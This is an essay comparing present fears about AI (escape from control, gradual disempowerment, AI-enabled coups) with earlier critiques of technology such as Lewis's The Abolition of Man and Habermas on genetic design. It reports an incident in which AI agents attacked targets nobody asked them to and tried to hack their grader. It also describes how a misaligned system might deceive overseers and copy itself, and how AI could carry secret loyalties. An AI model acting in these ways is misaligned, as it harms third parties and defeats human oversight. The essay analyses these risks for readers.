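# Is the Concern About AI New? Present Fears Compared With Earlier Critiques of Technology and Control Over Human Nature

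## The question, the writings it compares, and five ways a worry can be new

Since at least the 1860s, writers have warned that machines, technical experts or applied science would take away people's power to direct their own lives. Many people, including some who build artificial intelligence (AI), now give a similar warning about it. Sceptics answer that people have always predicted disaster from powerful technologies, and that the fear of AI is another false alarm. Others reply that no earlier technology could plan and act for itself, so past fears are a poor guide to this one.

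The argument grew louder in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts both statements and files them under "doomsaying". A Politico poll from the same month found that 63% of Americans think AI has the potential to destroy humanity, which Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, treats as a symptom of the panic in the title. (Thinking that AI has the potential is a good deal weaker than expecting it to happen.)

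Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, uses history to argue against alarm about AI. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw a nuclear world war coming and believed nothing could prevent it. Mueller says alarmists later moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and that AI is the threat they have left. His first example only partly supports his case, because the war the prime minister dreaded did come and killed tens of millions of people, though Europe's civilisation survived it.

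Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. He asks the reader to picture a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every one a human takes. A security adviser would have to call it "the single most serious national security threat" (quoted in Gizmodo). But Amodei also stresses continuity in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which sets AI's risks beside those of "many technologies before it". Some critics object less to the historical claim than to the people making it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed.

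### Three forms of the present concern

"Fear of AI" covers several fears. The best known is that AI systems will escape human control. Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its conduct line by line, and training can leave it with aims that nobody intended. A weak system with unintended aims is a nuisance, but one that could copy itself, deceive its overseers and break into computers might defeat every attempt to correct it. Amodei gives two reasons for worrying more about this since the summer of 2026. The first is that AI now does a growing share of building the next AI. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets that were unrelated to their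 task and that no one had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded them.

The damage was small, so Amodei is extrapolating when he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes do harmful things nobody requested, but much weaker evidence about how far a stronger swarm would get against defenders who also have stronger AI. Experts also disagree about the larger danger of losing control of AI. Some call it implausible while others find it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS International's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the odds are not fixed and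 depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Another fear is that people will gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles, without any machine revolting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on them. A shop sells coffee to anyone who can pay, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and their power to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall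 behind those that do not. People might stay comfortable and lose only their say in decisions, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a similar story. Companies adopt software that helps managers, the software ends up doing the managers' jobs, and eventually fully automated firms trade with one another without human input. Everyone benefits for years, and nobody can agree on when to stop. The weak point in such stories is the assumption that the technology keeps advancing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption, stated or unstated, throughout the accounts of gradual disempowerment. The American figures can't settle whether it holds, because they show only how much the economy depends on people now, not how fast that could change.

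Another fear is that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and all of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a handful of insiders could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power. Forethought acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Franzen, who dismisses the risk of extinction, holds a looser version of the same fear, that some humans will use AI to oppress and kill others.

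### The older writings

Critch and Russell trace the idea that advanced machines endanger humanity to fiction, beginning with Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to scientists such as Alan Turing in 1951. That line of descent covers only dangerous machines. Fears about experts, comfort and the remaking of people have their own ancestry, and the writings that matter most for a comparison with AI are these:

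- 1863: Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, suggests in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines are evolving and will one day rule people.
- 1909: E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" imagines people who live underground and depend on one vast machine for everything.
- 1932: Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* depicts a state that breeds, trains and drugs its citizens into contentment.
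- 1943: C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man*, warns of a few people who could decide what all later people will value.
- 1950: Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control in animals and machines, considers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* what automatic machines will do to society.
- 1954: Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, describes in *La Technique* a society in which the most efficient method wins in every field.
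- 1964: Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, writes in *One-Dimensional Man* of an industrial society that dissolves opposition through comfort.
- 1971: B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist, calls in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* for the scientific design of human behaviour.
- 1977: Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examines in *Autonomous Technology* the idea that technology has slipped from human control.
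- 1979: Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, asks in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*) for an ethics equal to technology's new reach.

Skinner advocated what most of the other writers feared. He is included because a warning is easier to judge when someone has seriously proposed the thing it warns against.

One could begin much earlier. Dan Churchwell's *Do Christians Fear the Rise of Machines?*, in Religion & Liberty Online, goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king tells the inventor of writing that an inventor is too fond of his invention to judge it. The dialogue also contains the complaint that writing will weaken memory. But the king was talking about a tool that people can put down. From Butler onward, the worry is that people will become unable to put the tool down, or will change so much that they no longer want to.

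### What the main terms mean

Human agency is people's ability, alone and together, to form their own aims and to affect what happens to them. Bengio and colleagues use "agency" more narrowly, for the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices, and use "authenticity" for having values that are truly one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. The wider sense suits the older writings better. Huxley's citizens, for example, can mostly do as they like but have no part in deciding what they like. If we judged their world only by freedom of action, we would find little wrong with it.

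Technocracy is government by technical experts, or by technical standards such as efficiency, instead of by political choice. A country can be technocratic without any scientists in office if it uses "what works best" to settle questions that citizens would otherwise argue about and vote on.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A misaligned system pursues aims its makers did not intend. This definition is ambiguous, because what a company wants from its system may differ greatly from what humanity wants from it. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to whole societies, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want.

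Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Amodei's warnings start at a lower level of ability, which he calls "powerful AI". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Much of the danger comes from this speed and number of copies, so it does not require any single mind to be beyond human understanding.

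"Human nature" is the hardest of these terms to define. Those who fear its alteration usually mean the needs, attachments, limits and moral sense that people have by birth and upbringing and that nobody designed. Examples include being born to particular parents, loving particular people, ageing, and being able to feel that an order is wrong. Those who hold this view can accept that this inheritance has flaws and changes over time. They argue that nobody has so far been able to plan it, so rulers have had to govern people as they are, and people have had something of their own by which to judge their rulers. A person designed to approve of the designer would lack that independent standard. Someone who thinks, as Skinner did, that circumstances shape conduct anyway will see less to lose and may prefer that the shaping be done well.

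### Five senses of "new"

People who argue over whether a worry is new often mean different things by "new". A worry may be new in the outcome it concerns, such as servitude or extinction. It may be new in the steps by which the technology would lead to that outcome. It may be new in its stakes, if the harm would reach more people than any earlier one or leave them no way to recover. It may be new in its evidence, when a measurement or an actual disaster replaces a guess. And it may be new in who voices it, since a warning from the engineers who built a technology differs from the same warning by a novelist.

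Fear of television in the 1950s makes a good first test, because hardly anyone now thinks it was on the scale of the fear of AI. About one American household in ten had a television set in 1950, and nearly nine in ten had one by 1960. Parents, teachers, clergy and politicians feared that it would make children violent, idle and dull. These fears were not new. *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) traces such alarms from the "dangerous novel" to video games, and the US Senate subcommittee that held hearings on television and juvenile delinquency in June 1954 had heard the case against comic books that spring. The supposed mechanism, that children copy what they see and neglect everything else, was the same one critics had described for cinema. Television did bring moving pictures into the home for hours every day, which is a difference of amount and perhaps deserves half a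 mark. The stakes were again the upbringing of a generation. There was little evidence when the alarm began, and a large British study published by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues in 1958 weakened the worry by finding milder effects than the critics had feared. The people voicing it were much the same sorts of people who had complained about films.

By contrast, the worry about the atomic bomb in 1945 was new in most of the five ways. The fear that a new weapon would end civilisation was at least a generation old. Mueller quotes examples from the years after the First World War, and H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914. But the way the harm would happen was new. Burning Tokyo in March 1945 had taken about 300 aircraft, while one aircraft with one bomb destroyed Hiroshima that August. It is less clear whether the stakes were new. A war with many such bombs threatened every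 large city on earth, but human extinction became a serious topic mainly with the far larger hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. The evidence was new, since it came from a test in the New Mexico desert and two ruined cities. The people raising the worry were new too. Physicists who had worked on the bomb warned the American government of an arms race in June 1945, before anyone had used it.

| Is the worry new in... | Television, 1950s | Atomic bomb, 1945 |
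|---|---|---|
| what is feared? | No | No |
| how the harm would come about? | Slightly | Yes |
| how much is at stake? | No | Partly |
| what evidence supports it? | Not at first; later studies eased the fear | Yes |
| who voices it? | No | Yes |

Even in these easy cases, the scores depend on wording. The bomb's mechanism is old if we describe it as "destruction of cities from the air", which bombers had been doing for years, and new if we describe it as "energy released from the nuclei of atoms", which no earlier weapon had used. With AI, the phrase "machines take over" makes Butler and Amodei sound alike, while a close description of how developers train a language model makes every earlier writer look irrelevant. A fair comparison has to describe the old fear and the new one in equal detail.

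### Old or new, true or false

A worry's age alone does not show whether it is correct. A worry can be old because people keep making the same mistake, because the danger is real and persists, or because someone foresaw what would only later become possible. Mueller takes a long list of past alarms as a reason to doubt the present one, while Churchwell takes a long tradition of caution about tools as a reason to trust it. Wells's atomic bombs are an example of foresight. He wrote about them thirty years before 1945, and anyone who dismissed the physicists that year because a novelist had already raised the idea would have been badly wrong.

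The newness of a worry doesn't show whether it is justified, either. During the Second World War, a few physicists on the atomic bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had had reason to fear this before, and calculations showed that it would not happen.

A worry often combines several claims, some true and some false. Morgenthau and others who expected nuclear war were right that the bombs could destroy whole countries, but so far they have been wrong that governments were bound to use them. Similarly, Plato was probably right that people who can look things up memorise less, but few of them would give up books to get the memory back. There is now some evidence for a similar worry about AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was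 introduced. One study of one skill does not prove a general decline in human competence, but it supports the worry more than repeating the old complaint would.

We can judge whether a worry is true by examining its mechanism, that is, whether each step from cause to harm can happen and whether anything would stop it. Worries expressed in similar words can have different mechanisms. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a "controlled monster" that might soon become "the monster in control". Amodei's essays, eighty years later, give a similar-sounding warning about very different machines. A computer of the 1940s could only carry out the calculations its operators set up, and it could not act on anything beyond them. Amodei describes agents that have already attacked machines nobody told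 them to attack. He may be wrong about what follows, but the failure of the newspapers' prediction is not evidence that he is, because the steps from cause to harm are different.

Present fears can mislead in the same way, because people describe all of them as "losing control". When a misaligned system escapes, there is a culprit and a moment when it happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists a "gradual loss of control", in which many systems and institutions take part and no single event marks the loss. In a coup, somebody takes all the control from everyone else. These dangers also need different remedies. Better alignment would directly reduce the danger of escape. But Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment, because the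 pressure comes from competition between firms and between states. And Forethought points out that AI systems that obey one person exactly could be just what a would-be dictator needs.

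## Power over human nature as power over later people

People ruled by a dictator with an army of obedient machines may still hate him. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis worried about rulers who could decide what people love and hate. Lewis taught English at Oxford and was becoming famous as a defender of Christianity, but he says plainly that he is not arguing for God's existence in this book, and most of its reasoning does not assume that God exists.

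### What Lewis was answering

*The Abolition of Man* began as three lectures that Lewis gave in Newcastle on consecutive evenings in February 1943. *After Humanity* (Ward, 2021), a guide to the book, describes the school textbook that Lewis used as his starting point. The textbook tells pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only talking about his own feelings. This way of thinking came from the literary critic I. A. Richards. A. J. Ayer, a philosopher who had taught at Oxford, held a stronger version of it. According to Ayer, someone who tells a thief that he acted wrongly states no fact beyond the theft and merely adds a tone of horror. Lewis thought that people who believed this would eventually ask why they shouldn't change other people's values.

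Eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, already had respectable supporters in many countries. By 1943 about thirty American states had passed laws under which doctors sterilised people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany had sterilised some 400,000 people. Lewis names eugenics, conditioning before birth, and propaganda based on a perfected psychology as the tools of the future. He also attacks C. H. Waddington, a biologist who tried to derive ethics from the direction of evolution. Lewis considered this a way of worshipping success. He says that many mild-eyed scientists in Britain mean, in the long run, the same thing as the rulers of Germany. That was unfair to most of them, since a person can want to plan schools or diets without wanting to breed a new kind of human.

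### The argument, step by step

Reduced to its premises, Lewis's argument runs like this:

1. What people call man's power over nature is power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument.
2. Over long periods it is also the power of earlier generations over later ones.
3. Science will one day reach human nature itself, and a few people will then be able to decide what all later people value.
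4. Those few, whom Lewis calls the conditioners, cannot take guidance from morality, because morality is one of the things they are deciding.
5. Only impulse is left to move them, so humanity ends up under the rule of whatever their heredity, digestion and moods happen to produce.

*The Abolition of Man* takes its title from this outcome. People set out to conquer nature, but when they succeed, a few people's unreasoned urges, which are themselves just nature, rule everyone.

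Lewis knows that adults have always shaped the young. He separates the old way from the new by asking whether the teacher is subject to what he teaches. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country believed it himself, and was passing on the best he had. A modern teacher who thinks the saying is nonsense, but finds it useful that young men should believe it, is doing something else. Lewis calls the father's way initiation, and compares it to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The teacher's way is conditioning, and resembles the work of a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. (The example was not academic for Lewis. As Ward recounts, he had fought in the First World War, and he lived for decades with the mother and sister of a friend who died in it.)

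The father and son share a moral law that neither of them invented. Lewis calls it the Tao, Chinese for "the Way", and illustrates it with an appendix of sayings from Egyptian, Norse, Hindu, Jewish, Chinese and other sources. He says that reformers can improve the Tao from within, but that anyone who steps outside it has no grounds for calling anything better or worse.

### How well the steps hold

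Lewis supports his claim about power over others with the examples of the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Other people can refuse to sell you a flight or a radio, and they can use planes to bomb you and radio to broadcast propaganda. Contraception lets living people decide who will exist later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay *On the abolition of man* (January 2024) applies Lewis to AI, thinks this treats very different things as the same. Selling someone a flight gives them an option they can decline, whereas bombing them removes options, and one person can gain power without anyone else losing it. He accepts a weaker claim, that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

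The milder claim is surely right, but Lewis's claim that power over nature must *always* be power over people is too strong. Since vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, everyone has been protected from it, and nobody can charge for that protection. Lewis might have replied that American and Russian laboratories still keep samples of the virus.

Power over later generations is also real, but it normally fades. Lewis himself says that each generation rebels against what it inherits. Parents who could design their children's wants would also leave them the tools to do so, and the children might use those tools to undo the work. One age could rule the future permanently only by making all its successors unwilling to change anything. Lewis imagines such an age in the thirtieth century (later editions say the hundredth), with a few hundred people ruling billions upon billions. He does not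 explain how their choices would last, given that human conditioners die and their heirs quarrel.

Lewis is also quick to assume that science will master human nature, though his own examples suggest otherwise. Plato wanted the state to raise infants without their parents, the Tudor writer Thomas Elyot would have kept men out of the nursery, and John Locke recommended leaky shoes and no poetry for children. Lewis was grateful that real mothers and children had defeated all these plans, but he expected an all-powerful state with an irresistible technique to break their resistance. Others shared this expectation. In 1955 Martin Heidegger said that the hydrogen bomb meant little beside the coming technological attack on human nature. But eighty years after Lewis's lectures, nobody can reliably produce a chosen character in a child. Most character traits depend on thousands of genetic differences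 with tiny effects, and on a great deal of luck. Lewis's premise is therefore best read as a hypothetical.

The argument depends on whether conditioners can use morality to decide what morality people will have. Lewis says they cannot, because duty is on trial and so cannot also be the judge. But having the power to change consciences does not remove one's own. Suppose a doctor invents a pill that abolishes guilt and wonders whether to put it in the water supply. She may refuse because she would feel guilty and because guilt stops her neighbours from hurting one another. She would be using her sense of guilt to help decide whether people should keep theirs, and that is not confused. Carlsmith makes a similar point about words. A person who could redefine "dog" to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

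Lewis would answer that without the Tao, the doctor has only her own preferences to go on. That is true if values are not objective, but he offers no proof that they are objective. He thinks this cannot be proved, and that even universal agreement would not convince someone who failed to see it. So he gives a reader who doubts the Tao little reason to believe in it.

The last step, from no morality to mere impulse, is weaker still. Lewis admits that some of the conditioners' impulses might be kind, but he doubts that kindness would survive without a moral tradition to encourage it. He also doubts that anyone in history has left traditional morality, gained power and used it well, but he examines no cases. A ruler's belief in a moral law does not protect his subjects, since inquisitors believed firmly in objective good and many eugenicists thought they were doing their duty to posterity.

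But Lewis also wants the moral law to "over-arch rulers and ruled alike", so that the ruled can hold their rulers to it. People can share this demand for accountability without sharing his view of what morality is. A citizen who takes a minister to court relies on a rule that binds them both, whether or not the rule has an objective basis.

### A third guide besides moral law and impulse

B. F. Skinner accepted and welcomed Lewis's conclusion, calling the abolition of this kind of man "long overdue". Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, wants to avoid that conclusion. He imagines a finished science of the brain that lets people add, remove or alter any of their own motives. He agrees with Lewis on half the problem, which is that we judge our motives by other motives, so a person who could change all of them would have no neutral basis for choosing which to have.

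Jordan considers a man who likes chocolate but wishes he did not, and whose friends may be pressing him to give it up. Jordan says the man can use knowledge of himself and the world to decide, and need not simply follow the stronger urge or consult a mystical law. He can find out why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life, how the taste evolved, and how his eating it affects other people and the environment. With such knowledge, people could even become more human by Lewis's own standard. For example, someone who values benevolence could make himself more benevolent.

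This is a good answer to the claim that only momentary impulse remains, but it does less to show what the man *ought* to want. Complete knowledge about chocolate does not settle whether his pleasure matters more than his health, and a cruel man who understood himself perfectly might just become better at cruelty. Jordan recognizes part of this difficulty when he says that everything depends on a person's state of mind at the first change, and that someone who has changed may no longer wish to change back.

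Jordan's essay leaves a bigger gap by deliberately setting aside the conditioners. It considers a man who edits himself, whereas Lewis feared people who edit others. However well a conditioner knows himself, the people he shapes still get no say. Jordan hopes that people will care less about dominating others once science shows that the wish to do so is left over from ancient contests over rank. Perhaps some would, but people still like sweet food even though biologists explained that taste some time ago.

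### Parents, teachers and genetic designers

Parents choose values for children who cannot consent, and schools do it on a large scale. Carlsmith argues that if there is no objective morality, Lewis's reasoning condemns both. Lewis's Roman father becomes a poultry-keeper whatever he tells his son about war, because any lesson he picks expresses only his own will. He might try to teach only what the boy would endorse on reflection, but a small child has no settled outlook to go by. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether a child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise lessons in sharing. Probably nothing about the child determines the answer yet, because a young child's values are still partly unformed and depend on how others shape them.

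Lewis would judge parents by whether they live under the law they teach, which is a poor way to tell good upbringing from bad. A mother who has lost her faith but sends her children to church because she thinks it will make them honest is conditioning them by his definition. A cult leader who believes every word he preaches to children who never meet an outsider is initiating them. Most of us would worry far more about the cult. The mother's children hear other views, can argue with her, and will leave home. Parents and teachers already practise a weak form of what Lewis fears. It is tolerable mainly because it is weak, because many adults with different aims do it, and because children can answer back.

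The ability to answer back is central to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's case against designing children. His book *The Future of Human Nature* appeared in German in 2001, when the prospect of parents choosing their children's genes was beginning to look realistic. Parents who want a basketball player might drill their son from the age of four. At fifteen, he could fight them over it and might win. If they instead select genes for great height, he can still refuse to play, but he can't change the body they chose for him by arguing with them.

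Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes Habermas's objection that the designer changes another person's starting conditions in an "asymmetrical and irrevocable way". Parents choose for a child who could never have chosen for them. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature* summarizes his view that the designed person will come to see herself as partly someone else's project, sharing the authorship of her life with others. Habermas thinks that people can treat one another as free and equal only if each can regard his life as his own. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can presume that the future person would agree, much as a doctor presumes that an unconscious patient wants to live, but we cannot presume consent to an enhancement that a reasonable person might turn down.

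Metapsychology raises the main objection, that Habermas misunderstands what genes do. Genes work together with food, upbringing and chance, and do not contain a plan for a life. If no one can programme a lawyer or a violinist, the designed child has about as much freedom as any other, and her sense of being a project rests on a mistake about biology. Habermas could point to traits such as height, which genes strongly influence and which shape what other people expect. But being tall because one's parents wished it seems a smaller injury than losing one's standing as an equal.

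Habermas and Lewis would both object to a planned humanity, but for different reasons. Lewis objects to what the choosers believe and what motivates them. For Habermas, even loving parents with excellent morals do wrong if they design their child, because the child cannot contest their choices. He bases his standard on what people owe one another as free and equal persons, so he does not need a law that stands above all human agreement. He can therefore accept an ordinary upbringing, even from parents who think that morality is a human invention.

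### Carlsmith on the people who shape AI

Carlsmith's essay belongs to a series on control in the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Its main foil is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects that a carelessly built AGI would kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks people with this outlook resemble Lewis's conditioners. They expect AI to speed up science so much that the AI's owners could set the values that guide the future. They treat values as natural phenomena that an engineer can learn to produce, and many of them deny that objective morality exists. They are also few in number. Carlsmith notes that even if the whole world took part in choosing, one generation would be deciding for a vastly larger number of later people.

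Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Someone would still have to build the process for working out what humanity would want, and that process would start from the preferences of people alive now.

AI developers also cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because an AI system picks up values from its training whether or not anyone thinks about them. In Yudkowsky's view, the values produced by lazily pursuing profit or scientific curiosity are deadly. Developers therefore seem to face a choice between tyranny over the future and letting it end in disaster.

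Carlsmith first asks what follows if Lewis is right that there is an objective moral law, a possibility he takes more seriously than many people in his circle do. If so, people who shape AI after giving up the search for moral truth might lose sight of it for good and steer the future away from it. People who believe in such a law could at least see themselves as helping an AI to recognise something real, like old birds teaching young ones to fly.

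Carlsmith thinks the book offers almost no help if Lewis is wrong that the Tao exists. Lewis warns that without the Tao, all shaping of values is tyranny. But the fact that a conclusion is awful is not evidence against it, and Lewis hardly considers what a decent person should do if there is no Tao. Carlsmith also argues that the warning rests on several mistakes.

To show that creating a person differs from altering one, he imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will instead create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. Diverting it doesn't wrong Alice, as breaking into her house and rewriting her brain would, because she never exists. As the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed, most of our influence on distant generations is similar, in that it changes which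 people will exist rather than altering people who already exist.

Suppose you know that Bob will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and you create him *because* he will choose joy. Lewis says that people are weaker if their makers have settled in advance how they will use their machines. Carlsmith says that Bob is as free as anyone, since nobody threatens him, he can think for as long as he likes, and he does what he most wants to do. If you learned tonight that some powerful being had made you because your values would suit its plans, you would be just as free to quit your job tomorrow. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. Those who reject compatibilism will not accept the example, but they object to causes in general. They would have to call Bob equally unfree if his values had come from blind chance, so the conditioners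 are not what makes him unfree.

The other mistake is to think that treating something as part of nature turns it into *mere* nature. A tree is still beautiful if a logger fails to notice its beauty, though it may lose that beauty when he saws it into planks. People who believe that brains produce values still become vegetarians, art critics and devoted friends. But Carlsmith shares Lewis's fear that people who regard values as raw material might handle them badly and ruin what was precious in them.

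These replies show that a person can be free even if someone else chose his values, but not that the chooser had any right to choose them. Carlsmith grants this and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. No copy has suffered what Alice would have suffered in her bed, and each is as free as Bob. Something has still gone badly wrong, and the most natural explanation is that one man decided a question in which everyone should have had a say.

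If there is no objective morality, people still have the morality they already hold. Carlsmith thinks we can go on asking whether someone consented to an influence, understood it, and could have walked away. The method also matters to him, as he is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not at all happy for them to adjust his neurons. Objective values would make little difference to this, since even a true morality would not give anyone permission to force it into people's heads.

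These norms challenge a common defence of AI training, that developers are creating Bob and not brainwashing Alice. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its behaviour suits them. Partway through, the system might have values that it would want to keep. If we can also wrong the system (which nobody yet knows how to establish), further training would look a good deal like brainwashing.

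Carlsmith does not conclude that developers must stop. He imagines a Nazi about to kill five children, and a dart that would permanently make him kind. Carlsmith says that firing the dart is permissible, and better than shooting the man, but that firing it at a law-abiding neighbour who simply loves paperclips is not permissible. By the same reasoning, retraining an AI that would otherwise kill people may be justified, but reshaping a harmless one into the ideal servant needs some further justification. The example leaves out a complication Carlsmith mentions elsewhere in the essay, which is that the people defending themselves against the AI also made it.

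Carlsmith also rejects the idea that we would do better to leave the future's values alone, because other people or nature would then shape them, and nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. He thinks people can shape later values well, but that civilisation is nowhere near ready to do it. Before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, he wants more wisdom and a fair, inclusive and politically legitimate process. Lewis had asked for rulers who submit to a law they did not make, whereas Carlsmith relies heavily on the process by which people decide.

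### Is the pursuit of AGI a form of eugenics?

Lewis thought eugenics would be one of the conditioners' tools. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to surpass human limits), effective altruism (the attempt to use evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously).

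*The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru and Torres, as summarised by Jaiswal (2025), distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve whole populations by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists hoped to enhance individuals through technology, and Gebru and Torres place the seven TESCREAL movements in this second wave. Globaia's notes on the paper identify Julian Huxley as a personal link between eugenics and transhumanism. Huxley, a biologist whose brother Aldous wrote *Brave New World*, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

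Gebru and Torres say the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive among those building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that the label lumps together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan concedes that the two men share large assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections. But someone who holds one of the seven views need not hold the rest, and many effective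 altruists worry about AI without wanting to surpass human limits. This weakens the claim that there is a single movement with a single creed, but leaves the historical claim about eugenics largely unaffected.

The historical claim has a different problem, because an idea's ancestry proves little about it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped to found modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but nobody thinks a drug trial continues eugenics because it uses their methods. Gebru and Torres need to show that today's developers rank human beings as the eugenicists did, and that the ranking affects what they build. AI systems do sometimes treat groups of people unfairly, but skewed data and commercial haste can cause that without any eugenic ideal. The complaint about power is stronger, and it does not depend on historical descent. A small group is deciding what kinds of minds will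 share the world with everyone else, and like the planners Lewis attacked, it says it is doing so for humanity's benefit.

### When the minds are machines

In 1943, Lewis feared that people would gain too much control over those they shaped, whereas the worry about misaligned AI is that developers have too little control over their systems. Lewis thought children's stubbornness had saved humanity from the educational plans of Plato and Locke, but stubbornness is less desirable in a powerful machine. Training an AI system also shapes people less directly than the conditioning Lewis feared. The company decides what the system will recommend, refuse and do for its users, but not what those users will love. Users can disagree with the system as long as they can manage without it.

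AI might also supply what Lewis's argument lacked, a way to make one generation's choices last. Lewis's conditioners were mortal and their heirs could disagree with them, but software need not wear out or be replaced by a successor with different values. Carlsmith points to recent work on whether AI could lock in a set of values for a very long time. No one has shown that it could. Copies of a program can break, people can alter them, and rivals can build others. But there is now a mechanism that people can study.

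The objection to the people making the choice has barely changed. Lewis asked what right a few people would have to decide what everyone after them would value. Habermas asked the same of parents, Gebru and Torres ask it of AI companies, and papal criticism of alignment by a few people raises the same objection. Success at alignment would not answer it, because the more precisely a company can set its systems' values, the more it has of the power Lewis feared. A company that could set them exactly would have to explain why its own staff should choose them and who could overrule the choice.

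## Scientific control of behaviour: what was feared, what was built, and what AI can do

Lewis assumed that his conditioners would have a technique that worked. On 4 September 1956, thirteen years after his lectures, B. F. Skinner and Carl Rogers, two of America's best-known psychologists, met in Chicago to debate what to do with such a technique. Skinner wanted to use it, but Rogers opposed this. Dooley points out in *Kuhn and Psychology* that neither man saw a need to argue that it was possible. Over the next two decades, an advertising man, a brain researcher and various prison doctors claimed to have some version of it, but most of their claims turned out to be exaggerated when checked. Since 2024, experiments have found that AI can influence people's opinions, but far less than Lewis or Skinner had in mind.

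### Where persuasion ends and control begins

Behaviour control is the use of psychology, drugs, surgery or machines to make people act or think as someone else intends. Coercion works by threats, so a man who pays a blackmailer knows he is being forced and keeps his own opinion of the blackmailer. Persuasion offers people reasons they can examine and reject. Education, when it goes well, leaves pupils better able to judge things for themselves, including their teacher.

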